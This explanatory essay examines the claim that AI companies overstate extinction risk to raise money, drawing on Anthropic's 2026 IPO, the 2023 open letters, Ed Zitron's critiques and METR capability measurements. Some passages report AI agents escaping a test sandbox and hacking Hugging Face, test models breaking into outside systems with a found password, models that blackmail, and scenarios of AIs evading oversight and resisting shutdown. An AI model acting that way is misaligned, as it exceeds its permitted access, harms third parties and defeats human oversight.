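# The argument that AI extinction warnings are overstated to raise money

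## What is the dispute about?

Since 2023 the heads of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have warned publicly that their technology could wipe out humanity, and they have also raised tens of billions of dollars to build more of it. Some critics think the warnings are a kind of advertising, because a product that its own maker calls powerful enough to end the world may sound to investors like the most valuable product ever sold. Researchers who take the danger seriously, many of them at universities, reply that it is real regardless of who profits from talking about it.

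In October 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, put the warning and the request for money in one document: its prospectus, the disclosure that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic told potential shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risk warnings take up about a third of the text, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic also conceded that its success depends on building the best models, and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

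Risk warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence of salesmanship, because a company must list whatever might hurt its investors. But Anthropic's filing also includes a founders' letter, whose content the law does not dictate, and it describes a company founded largely to secure AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, judged that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's "main selling point".

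### What the warnings are about

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The dispute is about large language models, which learn from text to produce text, code and actions. The gravest warnings are about the possibility that these models will turn into superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

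Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes the two routes to catastrophe that experts mostly worry about. In the first, people misuse a very capable system, for example to help them make a biological or chemical weapon or attack a country's essential infrastructure. In the second, people lose control of the system because its developers fail at alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers or users intend. The system then evades oversight, copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down. Many researchers fear loss of control most when it is combined with self-improvement, where AI builds stronger AI faster than anyone can check the results.

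People in the field call their estimates of the danger "p(doom)", the probability of doom. Some mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation, so two people who both answer "10%" may disagree. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put his figure between 10% and 25%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, describes that as the chance that AI destroys humanity, while Axios describes it as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, which is broader. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, estimates 10% to 20% but adds that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 judged the systems of its day incapable of causing a loss of control, so the argument is largely about how dangerous future systems will be.

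### How a frontier lab pays for its work

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Google funds DeepMind, but OpenAI and Anthropic have to find their own funding. Anthropic's accounts show where its money comes from.

Part of Anthropic's money comes from customers. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the financial data company PitchBook, estimates that Anthropic's sales were running at $47 billion a year in late May 2026, up from $1 billion in late 2024. But in the first quarter of 2026 the company spent 71 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing alone. Investors cover the costs that sales don't. That spring they put in $65 billion, in a round that valued the whole company at $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

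Some of the investors are also suppliers. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon, whose cloud business rents out computing power, has invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more. According to Rolfes, Amazon and Google are both the company's largest shareholders and its largest sources of revenue. Anthropic also rents more than 220,000 processors from SpaceX, which has a competing AI division, for $1.25 billion a month.

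AI companies are also turning to the stock market for money. On November 18, 2026, Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The company itself was selling about 956 million of them, for roughly $79 billion before fees. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that this was the largest initial public offering on record and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. It also notes that Anthropic still loses money under standard accounting rules and has signed deals that oblige it to spend $900 billion in the coming years. According to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026), OpenAI plans to go public in the first half of 2027 and is meanwhile seeking up to $20 billion from private investors. It had sought $30 billion, but investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

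Investors who pay such prices are counting on future earnings. Rolfes worked backwards from the $965 billion valuation to find out how large a buyer had to believe those earnings would be. The calculation starts from free cash flow, the money a company has left after paying for its costs and investments. If shareholders want a return of 12% a year, and growth settles at 3% a year in the long run, the price makes sense only if Anthropic generates $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030. At the time of the note, it had generated none. A mature company of this kind might keep 30 to 35 cents of each dollar of sales as free cash flow, so sales in 2030 would have to reach $345 billion to $450 billion, at least seven times their level in mid-2026.

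Rolfes values the company at $180 billion to $290 billion under pessimistic assumptions and $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion under optimistic ones, with the same products and customers today in both cases. Anyone who can change beliefs about 2030 can therefore move the price by hundreds of billions of dollars, which makes the critics' suspicion reasonable.

Still, Rolfes's calculations include sales and margins but not danger. A warning of extinction raises the price only if investors infer from "this could kill everyone" that "this will sell", and the same warning can also lead them to expect bans, lawsuits and damages. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In Anthropic's video for prospective shareholders, Amodei spoke of "an age of miracles" and of risks that the company must manage carefully, according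 to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

### The two letters of 2023

The suspicion predates the share sales. It took shape around two public letters in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT made the technology famous.

The first, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), appeared in late March. The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found the institute, a non-profit. Its letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose it if the labs would not. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. The signatories asked whether humanity should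 "risk loss of control of our civilization", and whether it should let machines spread propaganda and automate away fulfilling jobs. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), as well as Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The list eventually passed 31,000 names.

Executives of the major AI companies did not sign the letter, as the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) later pointed out. This counts against reading the letter as the labs' marketing, since it asked them to stop work on their main product. Musk's support for it is more suspicious, because he was soon reported to be backing a rival to ChatGPT, and a pause by the leading companies would have helped him catch up.

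Critics answered the letter within days. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), whose research the letter had cited, responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of its proposals but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" drowned them out. They wrote that the letter's signatories worried about imaginary digital minds and ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power in a few hands. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the letter an example of "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts and amplifies exaggerated claims about a technology. They thought the letter would help the companies it was meant to restrain by portraying them as "creators of otherworldly tools" and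 giving them an excuse to keep their models secret.

Brian Merchant went further the same week in *Afraid of AI?* (Los Angeles Times, 2023). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he was "a little bit scared" of what he was building. Merchant argued that an executive would keep saying this about his own product because it helped market it. Frightened consumers would try the chatbot out of curiosity. More important, frightened managers would buy it to avoid falling behind their competitors, much as managers had bought factory automation in the 1970s and 1980s. Merchant inferred this purpose from the commercial benefit and from OpenAI's conduct, without a memo or witness to confirm it. People who truly feared their product, he argued, would not attach it to a search engine.

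The second letter, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came out on May 30, and this time the executives signed, including Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Its single 22-word sentence states that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, who had left Google earlier that year to speak freely, also signed, as did Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Leaders of Meta did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement did not ask any company to stop or change anything, so it was far easier to sign than the March letter.

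The replies came the same day. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) granted that AI might be raising the chance of extinction, but argued that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They added that the executives should shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments if they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone. Instead, the executives were proposing regulations that would "further cement their power". Dylan Baker, an engineer at the research institute that Gebru founded, told Popular Science (*Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*) that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called it a bluff, but wrote of the signatories, "They mean well. Most of them." Dan Hendrycks, the center's director,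 answered that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

The technology critic Ed Zitron has since built the suspicion into a broader case against the AI business. The suspicion resurfaced in September 2026, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning and a senior colleague backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people saw the colleague's post as either a blunder or "fear marketing" ahead of the share sale.

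### Three claims in one complaint

Baker's phrase combines three claims. The overstatement claim is that the warnings greatly overstate the danger of AI catastrophe. The benefit claim is that the warnings bring AI companies money, customers or influence, whatever the speaker intends. The motive claim is that company leaders give the warnings to gain those benefits.

Suppose that a locksmith goes from door to door and warns a street about burglars. Perhaps the burglaries are as common as he says, and he came only because thieves had robbed his mother, but his sales double all the same. Then the benefit claim is true of him and the other two are false. Or he misread the police figures and came out of honest worry, and the neighbours all bought dogs. He overstated the danger, but he neither gained by it nor meant to. Or he cared about nothing except selling locks, in a street where burglars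 really were at work, and the neighbours still bought dogs. In that case only the motive claim holds. (An AI company is an odder figure than the locksmith, since by its own account it makes the burglar's tools as well as the locks.)

The 2023 critics differed in which of the three claims they made. Gebru and colleagues mainly made the overstatement claim. Narayanan and Kapoor added the benefit claim but did not accuse the letter's signatories of seeking the benefit. Merchant made the motive claim explicitly, while Rushkoff nearly withdrew it for most of the people he was criticising. The critics also disagreed about what the benefit was. Lazar and colleagues feared rules that would entrench the big companies. But according to an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, doomsday talk "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating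 the industry".

Different evidence bears on each claim. The relevant evidence for the overstatement claim is what AI models can do, how they behave in tests, and how well their safeguards hold. For example, Mills reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes four of the company's models breaking into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to take administrator's control. The company found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. The incident is some evidence that such systems can do harm, but much weaker evidence that they would turn against their makers.

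One claim in the dispute is that extinction warnings bring AI companies money and influence, and testing it requires comparisons. Anthropic's record share sale followed a season of loud warnings, some from Amodei, but OpenAI had to lower its fundraising targets in the same season. The two companies have different customers and costs, so comparing them cannot settle whether warnings help. Investors' stated reasons for buying would be better evidence, as would changes in prices and deal terms just after a warning.

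Motives are harder to establish, and the best evidence would be private messages. Without them, it helps to know whether a speaker gave the same warning before having a company to fund, and whether they kept giving it when doing so was against their interests. Proof of a financial motive would be a reason to trust the speaker less, especially where there is no evidence beyond their word, but it would not change how large the danger is. The motive claim is also about company leaders, so it does not explain why Hinton signed a warning after he had resigned from Google.

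## What does Ed Zitron argue?

Ed Zitron came to technology criticism from public relations, and runs a small publicity firm, EZPR. He started his newsletter, *Where's Your Ed At*, as a hobby. It grew from 300 subscribers to more than 60,000 by the time he appeared on Guy Kawasaki's podcast *Remarkable People*, and to nearly 115,000 by August 2026, according to *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (Zitron, 2026). A paid edition costs $70 a year, and single issues often run past 10,000 words. His weekly podcast, *Better Offline*, has reached Spotify's top 20 for technology shows. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the programmer Dan Luu calls him the "most widely cited AI skeptic I've seen".

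Zitron's critics can make the obvious objection that his publicity firm divides his loyalties. In recommending Tommy Craggs's WIRED profile of him, Longreads (2025), a site that recommends long articles, described Zitron as an "unrepentant technopessimist" who was still a publicist for mostly technology clients, "including some in the AI space". Zitron told Craggs that his attacks on the AI industry had not lost the firm any business, according to passages that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions*. That answer leaves the question of divided loyalty open. In August 2026 Zitron added that the paid newsletter and the podcast "are now my business", and that the newsletter had begun beside "another job I no longer really do". Around that time, the home page of *Ed Zitron's Where's Your Ed At* still described him as "a PR person and writer".

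Zitron's AI clients are a weak objection to his argument. They would give him a reason to go easy on the industry, yet he has called the head of OpenAI a con artist. He now has a larger financial interest in his readers, who pay him for news of an AI bubble. Longreads saw part of his appeal in "the seductive promise of some great comeuppance for the industry", and his sales would suffer if the boom never ended. Zitron may well believe everything he writes, but the executives he accuses could also believe what they say.

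### The portrait of Sam Altman

Zitron's view of AI grew out of an older complaint about technology companies, which he calls the Rot Economy. In *Software Has Eaten The Media*, he argues that markets reward endless growth in revenue and market share, whether or not a company makes a good product. He blames this pursuit of growth for worse Google results and for iPhones that repeatedly show their owners advertisements.

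In June 2024 Zitron applied the idea to Sam Altman. *Silicon Valley's False Prophet* portrays Altman as a man whose one real talent is making powerful people believe in him. His first company, a location-based social network called Loopt, never caught on, but it got him into Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he later ran. Emmett Shear, who was there at the same time, recalled being surprised that Altman could close deals with the phone company Boost Mobile without an actual product. Zitron thinks Altman uses the same method on a larger scale at OpenAI. He thinks people should have laughed when Altman said he wanted to raise $7 trillion for chip manufacturing, but they discussed the figure seriously.

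Zitron wrote that ChatGPT "isn't inherently useless", but that Altman knew it was "impossible to generate the kind of funding and hype he needs" from its actual achievements. The hype Zitron objected to was still hopeful, with promises of a virtual brain and of "a super smart person that knows everything about you".

Zitron discussed warnings in response to an open letter of the same month, in which insiders at AI companies asked their employers for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. He called the letter "a monument to the marketing machine that Altman has created", but did not accuse its signatories of marketing. He thought they were "desperately afraid of the computer coming alive and killing them" when they should have feared Altman. In this version of the critique, the people who give warnings have been misled by the marketing. Zitron also granted that AI raised "genuine safety issues",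 and he took seriously a former OpenAI researcher's complaint that the company's security was "egregiously insufficient".

Zitron also cited Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, who said the board had dismissed Altman in 2023 over a pattern of deception that included inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. Her testimony is a good reason to check Altman's claims, but poor evidence that he exaggerates danger. A chief executive who misinforms his board about safety work is more likely to be making the company look safer than it is.

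### Why the companies need so much money

Zitron made the financial part of his case in 2024 and 2025. Kawasaki reports that he called OpenAI "one of the most successful cons of all time" and said it burned billions of dollars with no path to profit. On the Media's *Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron*, a public-radio interview from early 2025, was about how DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with a cheap and capable model, threatened to burst the American AI bubble.

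Zitron's fullest account of AI companies' finances is in *I Will Never Respect A Website*, an April 2026 essay that also contains his case against catastrophe warnings. He starts with prices. AI companies charge many business customers by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes, but sell individuals a flat monthly subscription. In 2025 Zitron pointed out that subscribers to Anthropic's $100 and $200 plans could use thousands of dollars' worth of tokens, and he suggested that the company would start to ration them. In early 2026 Anthropic did tighten its limits at busy hours. Zitron concludes that the labs created much of the demand for AI with prices they could not sustain.

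Zitron also argues that a lab has to order computing power long before it knows how many customers will need it, because a data centre takes a year or two to build. He quotes an example Dario Amodei gave in a February 2026 interview. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To be ready for that, the company would have to commit to $1 trillion of computing a year, or $5 trillion over five years. If revenue then came to $800 billion instead, Amodei said, nothing on earth could keep the company from going bankrupt. A lab that orders too little has to buy more computing at the last minute, at a higher price. OpenAI told investors that this had cut its profit margins in 2025.

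Zitron takes all this as proof that the labs have bet on near-impossible growth and will run out of money unless somebody keeps funding them. Amodei was explaining why to order cautiously, so the example shows less recklessness than Zitron sees in it. But it does show how much a lab's survival depends on forecasts and on finding investors who believe them.

### Doom as a sales method

The essay's title comes from Zitron's view that ChatGPT and Claude are no more than websites. He suggests that readers replace the word "agent" with "app" in articles about AI. For example, an IBM executive described AI agents that scan his calendar for client meetings and draft a list of ten things he needs to know for each. Zitron considers this a website that summarises documents. He accepts that language models write code and that many developers use them, but he thinks far fewer would without a huge publicity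 campaign and pressure from employers.

Zitron accuses Altman and Amodei of resorting to "AI doomerism" to win publicity, sales and money from investors. He writes that frightening talk boosts a company's valuation and sells software based on things the software "absolutely cannot and will not do in the future".

Part of the method, Zitron argues, is to make the leaders seem indispensable. He illustrates this with a mock confession, "you should be scared of us and the things we're making", from an executive who thinks nobody else is brave enough to say so. When an executive worries aloud about holding so much power, he also tells his listeners that he holds it. The 2024 portrait of Altman opened with a similar idea, that the technology industry "has craved a messiah" since Steve Jobs died.

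Zitron uses "doomerism" broadly, and many of his examples are about work. He objects to Amodei's talk of AI eliminating half of white-collar jobs, and when he explains how doom attracts capital, he cites the threat of a technology that will "take everybody's jobs". A prediction of mass unemployment also implies that employers would save on wages, a benefit that extinction would not bring. Evidence that job warnings sell software would therefore not show that extinction warnings do.

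The essay ends with a list of things that the two men should stop saying. Zitron wants them to stop calling themselves scared of their models or uncomfortable with their own power, "unless they wish to shut down their services", and to stop wondering aloud whether the models are conscious. He wants Altman to stop predicting when superintelligence will arrive. He also thinks company documents should no longer describe models that "blackmail" people or break out of containment. That complaint is aimed partly at the system card for Anthropic's model Mythos, the document in which the lab reports its tests of the model. Above all, he wants the executives to describe what the models do now and stop trying to "extrapolate their future capabilities".

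Most safety researchers would also like accurate reports of tests, but they could not accept Zitron's ban on extrapolation, because every warning about a future system is an extrapolation. Under his rule, executives would have to keep quiet even if they had excellent grounds for alarm. The same would apply to excellent grounds for hope, which Zitron would probably consider an advantage.

### The argument in six steps

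Zitron spreads his reasoning over several long essays. Put in order, it comes to six premises:

1. Large language models are ordinary software. They help with small tasks, are too unreliable for large ones, and will stay that way.
2. They cost more than they earn.
3. The companies that make them therefore need a constant supply of new capital.
4. Investors provide that capital because they believe in a vast future, since present achievements would not justify it.
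5. Fear feeds this belief as well as hope does, because both depict the software as immensely powerful.
6. Leaders who believed their own warnings would act differently.

Zitron concludes that the leaders give the warnings to raise money, and that the catastrophe they describe will not happen. Premises 2 to 6 bear on the first conclusion, and only premise 1 supports the second. A company's losses don't show that it is harmless, since a chemical plant that loses money every year can still poison a river.

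Premise 1 also has to hold for the future, because the gravest warnings are about systems that do not exist yet. Zitron accepts this, and writes that language models "will always hallucinate", meaning they will always state some falsehoods as fact. In 2024 his reason was that the technology rests on mathematics and works nothing like a human mind. That may be true, but a person who misuses a model to attack a power grid does not need it to have a mind. In the August manifesto, Zitron gives the following year's models one line, saying that he has tried to imagine what they could do and the answer was "the same thing, I guess?" He gives no argument for this forecast, and Luu points out that in 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company", a year before its revenue grew by 22%.

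Zitron has little first-hand evidence. He has used a language model to fix an add-on for his son's copy of Minecraft, which took half an hour and more or less worked, and a few times to explain a crash log. These small tasks reveal very little about what the strongest models can do for an expert. The blogger Nick Heer, whom Tsai quotes, complains that Zitron's default position is that AI "has little use". This is a little unfair, because Zitron concedes in the manifesto that models can speed up "small units of work".

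Unreliable software can also be dangerous. Zitron mocks Anthropic for proudly announcing that its model had scored 55.3% on a test of financial tasks. An accountant with that score would lose the job, but attackers can often try again or move on to another target, so software that fails too often for office work may be good enough for crime. Zitron himself sees danger in unreliable software, and his manifesto warns against giving "a mindless software tool" access to a computer's files because it may delete them.

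Of the premises about money, the claim that fear of AI brings in investment has the least support. Zitron notes that the industry raised more than $162 billion in two years while it talked about putting people out of work. He names no investor who paid because of a warning, and the same investors were also hearing promises of enormous profits. Many people who work at the labs dispute the last premise, that anyone who feared AI would stop building it.

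### The attack on Altman's home

Zitron published the April essay shortly after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Nobody was hurt, and the authorities caught a suspect. According to the news reports Zitron cites, the suspect had a manifesto that listed the names and addresses of Altman and other AI executives and justified the attack by citing AI's threat to humanity. His Instagram account suggested that he had drawn partly on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

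Altman at first seemed to link the attack to a critical article about him by the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, but later said he regretted some of his words. He also called for calmer rhetoric and "fewer explosions in fewer homes". Zitron agreed that the rhetoric had to change, and said Altman and Amodei were the ones who had to change it. He condemned the attack as morally wrong and called it "the direct result of the AI industry's deceptive and manipulative scare campaign".

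Zitron offers two explanations of how talk led to violence. The first is that people who cannot afford a house keep hearing that AI will take their jobs, while they watch AI companies raise as much money as they like. The second is that someone unstable took the talk of extinction literally. Reporting on the manifesto fits the second explanation much better. Even then, "direct result" is too strong, since millions of people have heard the same warnings without attacking anyone.

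Even if Zitron is right that the warnings caused the violence, that wouldn't show they are false or insincere, because a true and honest warning can also drive someone to violence. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* also connects the violence with years of dangerous rhetoric. But while Zitron calls the executives' warnings disingenuous, Gizmodo calls them "as much a sales tactic as they were an earnest prediction", which allows that an executive could believe the warnings and also profit from them.

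### Authors who run no AI company

The claim about motive doesn't fit the book that may have influenced the attacker well, because neither of its authors runs an AI company. They work at a non-profit research institute and want governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Zitron dismisses them as "overly-verbose dunces". He is just as rude about Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI improves itself so fast that humans may lose control of it. Zitron counts Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo among the promoters of the scare campaign and faults the New York Times for giving them credibility.

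Zitron connects the book to the industry by writing that "the fearmongering of Altman himself" inspired it. The dates make this unlikely. Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, was writing about the danger of superhuman AI long before anyone founded OpenAI in 2015, and The Diff's *Longreads + Open Thread* credits him with having "in a real sense" invented the field. Zitron also mentions that Altman said in 2023 that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize, which suggests that Yudkowsky influenced Altman more than Altman influenced him.

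The motive claim, as Zitron states it, cannot apply to writers who want governments to stop the labs from building their most ambitious product, because those writers are not trying to raise the labs' valuations. A critic could accuse them of wanting royalties, donations or fame, but that is a separate accusation and needs its own evidence. The benefit claim fits them better, because a company can gain from a warning it did nothing to produce. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, thought the signatories of the 2023 pause letter were helping the labs by accident.

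Yudkowsky's long record also weakens the case against the executives. If only people with AI shares to sell had ever predicted catastrophe, money would be the obvious explanation for the prediction. But people with no shares to sell made it first, and the executives may have heard it from them and believed it. (They may also have heard it and seen its uses.)

### From September to November 2026

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, was another person unlikely to be warning about AI to raise money. His post on X had 159 million views by the time Newton's *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) came out. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, concedes that people can reasonably suspect AI companies of marketing when they talk about danger, but Coxon had just quit his job at one. In *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, Zitron (2026) attacked Coxon mostly on grounds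 other than fundraising.

One of Zitron's objections is that Coxon was vague. He quotes a Fortune journalist, Emily Forlini, who complained that Coxon identified no project that someone could shut down, shared no emails or screenshots, and suggested no new law. This is a fair criticism of Coxon as a witness. Zitron also ridicules Coxon's claim that an AI system could make ten thousand copies of itself, arguing that a large model takes up terabytes of memory. This objection is weaker because labs already run many copies of a model at once to serve customers, although a runaway model would need to find similar hardware.

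Zitron also complained that Coxon had ignored the people AI has already harmed. He listed cases in which ChatGPT had allegedly coached a suicide or helped with mass shootings, and the gas turbines that power a data centre and pollute Black neighbourhoods. He inferred that Coxon "does not really care about the actual harms of AI". He also mentioned an unnamed "non-profit or PR firm" that had set up a television interview. Hiring a publicist shows that someone wanted the message to spread, but not that the message was meant to raise money for Anthropic. In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026) cited a post by Zitron on how briefly Coxon had worked at Anthropic, and went further than he did by describing a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic".

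In the same essay, Zitron admitted that this time "the narrative got a little out of hand" and that many people were now "really scared of AI". This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a campaign that serves the companies, unless the public's fear also brings in money. Fortune suggested that the post spread so widely because the public was already anxious about jobs, data centres and a recent break-in by OpenAI's software.

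The break-in had happened that summer, while OpenAI was testing new models on ExploitGym, a collection of 869 hacking exercises. Its AI agents escaped from the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Zitron objects to accounts in which the AI had "plans" or acted of its own accord, because they shift blame away from OpenAI. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and frequent guest on *Better Offline*, also blames the company. He says it took a common kind of software agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran it without adequate containment. Even if OpenAI is responsible, the software was still able to break into a real company.

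Newport also doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, so he and Zitron largely agree about the technology but disagree about the people building it. Newport writes that lab leaders and many of their employees see themselves "as prophets attempting to usher in a new Messianic age", and he thinks this belief makes them careless about the damage they do. He can therefore hold that the risk of superintelligence is overstated without thinking that anyone is faking the fear.

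Zitron has kept writing about the AI industry's finances. *Annualized Enron Rate*, from October, and *Running Dry*, from November, both list his recent guides to AI debt, the chipmaker Nvidia and the software company Oracle, which he expects OpenAI to destroy (Zitron, 2026). He now also warns of a financial catastrophe. In 2024 he thought the end of the boom would be "a brutal realignment" for one industry. By September 2026 he was warning that OpenAI and Anthropic had concentrated so much risk in the debt markets that ordinary people might pay for it through their pension funds and insurance premiums, or live through the downturn he believes is coming.

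## Are the models and the business as weak as Zitron says?

Zitron claims that language models are weak and have more or less stopped improving, and that the companies selling them cannot earn enough to cover their costs. Either claim could be true without the other, since a company can lose a lot of money on excellent software.

### When did the models peak?

In *Have We Reached Peak AI?*, Zitron wrote in March 2024 that the progress of OpenAI's models had "unquestionably slowed". He thought AI could do "not that much, and not much more in the future", and he gave the industry nine months to prove itself "before the apocalypse comes", by which he meant a financial one. He had met only one person in the past year who used ChatGPT, a writer who wanted synonyms. His position was defensible at the time. Salesforce had told investors that it was not counting on a material contribution from its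 AI products, and Adobe had failed to earn much from its own.

By December Zitron was more certain, declaring in *Godot Isn't Making it* that the technology had peaked and that its products had "effectively been trapped in amber for over a year". He argued that labs had improved their models by training them on ever more text and computing power, and that they were running out of text. He also thought the models would always hallucinate. His view had some support. Bloomberg had just reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were struggling to build better models, and that OpenAI's next one had fallen short of the company's hopes.

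The labs found ways around both obstacles. One was reinforcement learning, which drove the gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model attempts a problem, a computer program checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires problems with checkable answers but very little new human writing. Another was to let a model run the code it writes, read the error messages and try again until the code works. Luu pointed out in 2024 that a simple loop of this kind already made AI a passable programmer. The model still makes things up, but fewer of these errors remain in the finished work.

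Luu reports that Zitron was still writing in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". In the middle of that year, he admitted limited improvement.

### How long a task can a model finish?

The best-known measure of whether models are improving comes from METR, a non-profit that tests them. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. Models tend to succeed at tasks that take people a few minutes and fail at tasks that take people weeks. METR looks for the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time, and calls this the model's time horizon.

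To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI progress. The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time, which comes to this:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success, P, is one half. A model with a ten-hour horizon finishes about half of the tasks that take an expert ten hours, which is impressive but hardly reliable. Setting P to 0.8 shows that the model finishes four out of five tasks of length h × 4^(−1/b), which would be only a quarter of the horizon if b were 1.

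In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. On November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the technology had peaked in 2024, horizons would have stayed flat.

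The growth in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the exact number of hours. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous statistician on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a horizon of 27 hours could really be anything from about 12 to about 62. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because the same error would shift the older horizons too. It could still be wrong if METR used faster people for its harder tasks, which remains untested.

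A more serious doubt is whether tasks in a test resemble tasks at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs in their own research. He looked at the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the *AI 2027* scenario both ratios were above 100. Naam still calls the real abilities impressive, and OpenAI's internal horizon did grow between June and October, only much more slowly than the forecasts implied. His figures are bad news for people who expect superintelligence next year, and they don't help anyone who thought progress had ended. (Luu, who has no patience with Zitron, thinks METR's measure is meaningless and that general impressions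 are a better guide.)

### Work that a computer cannot mark

Scores have also risen on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI makes by combining many tests into one scale. The best score has gone up by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous high, according to that month's issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*.

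The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are even harder to reconcile with the claim that the technology has stopped improving. On September 8 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In November he and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force, made with a great deal of help from AI, as the mathematician Terence Tao described on his blog. Between the two proofs, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction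 Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later over a sign error.

Models have an advantage in mathematics and coding because a computer can often check the answer. They do much worse at tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who criticised the 2023 pause letter, said these results did not surprise him.

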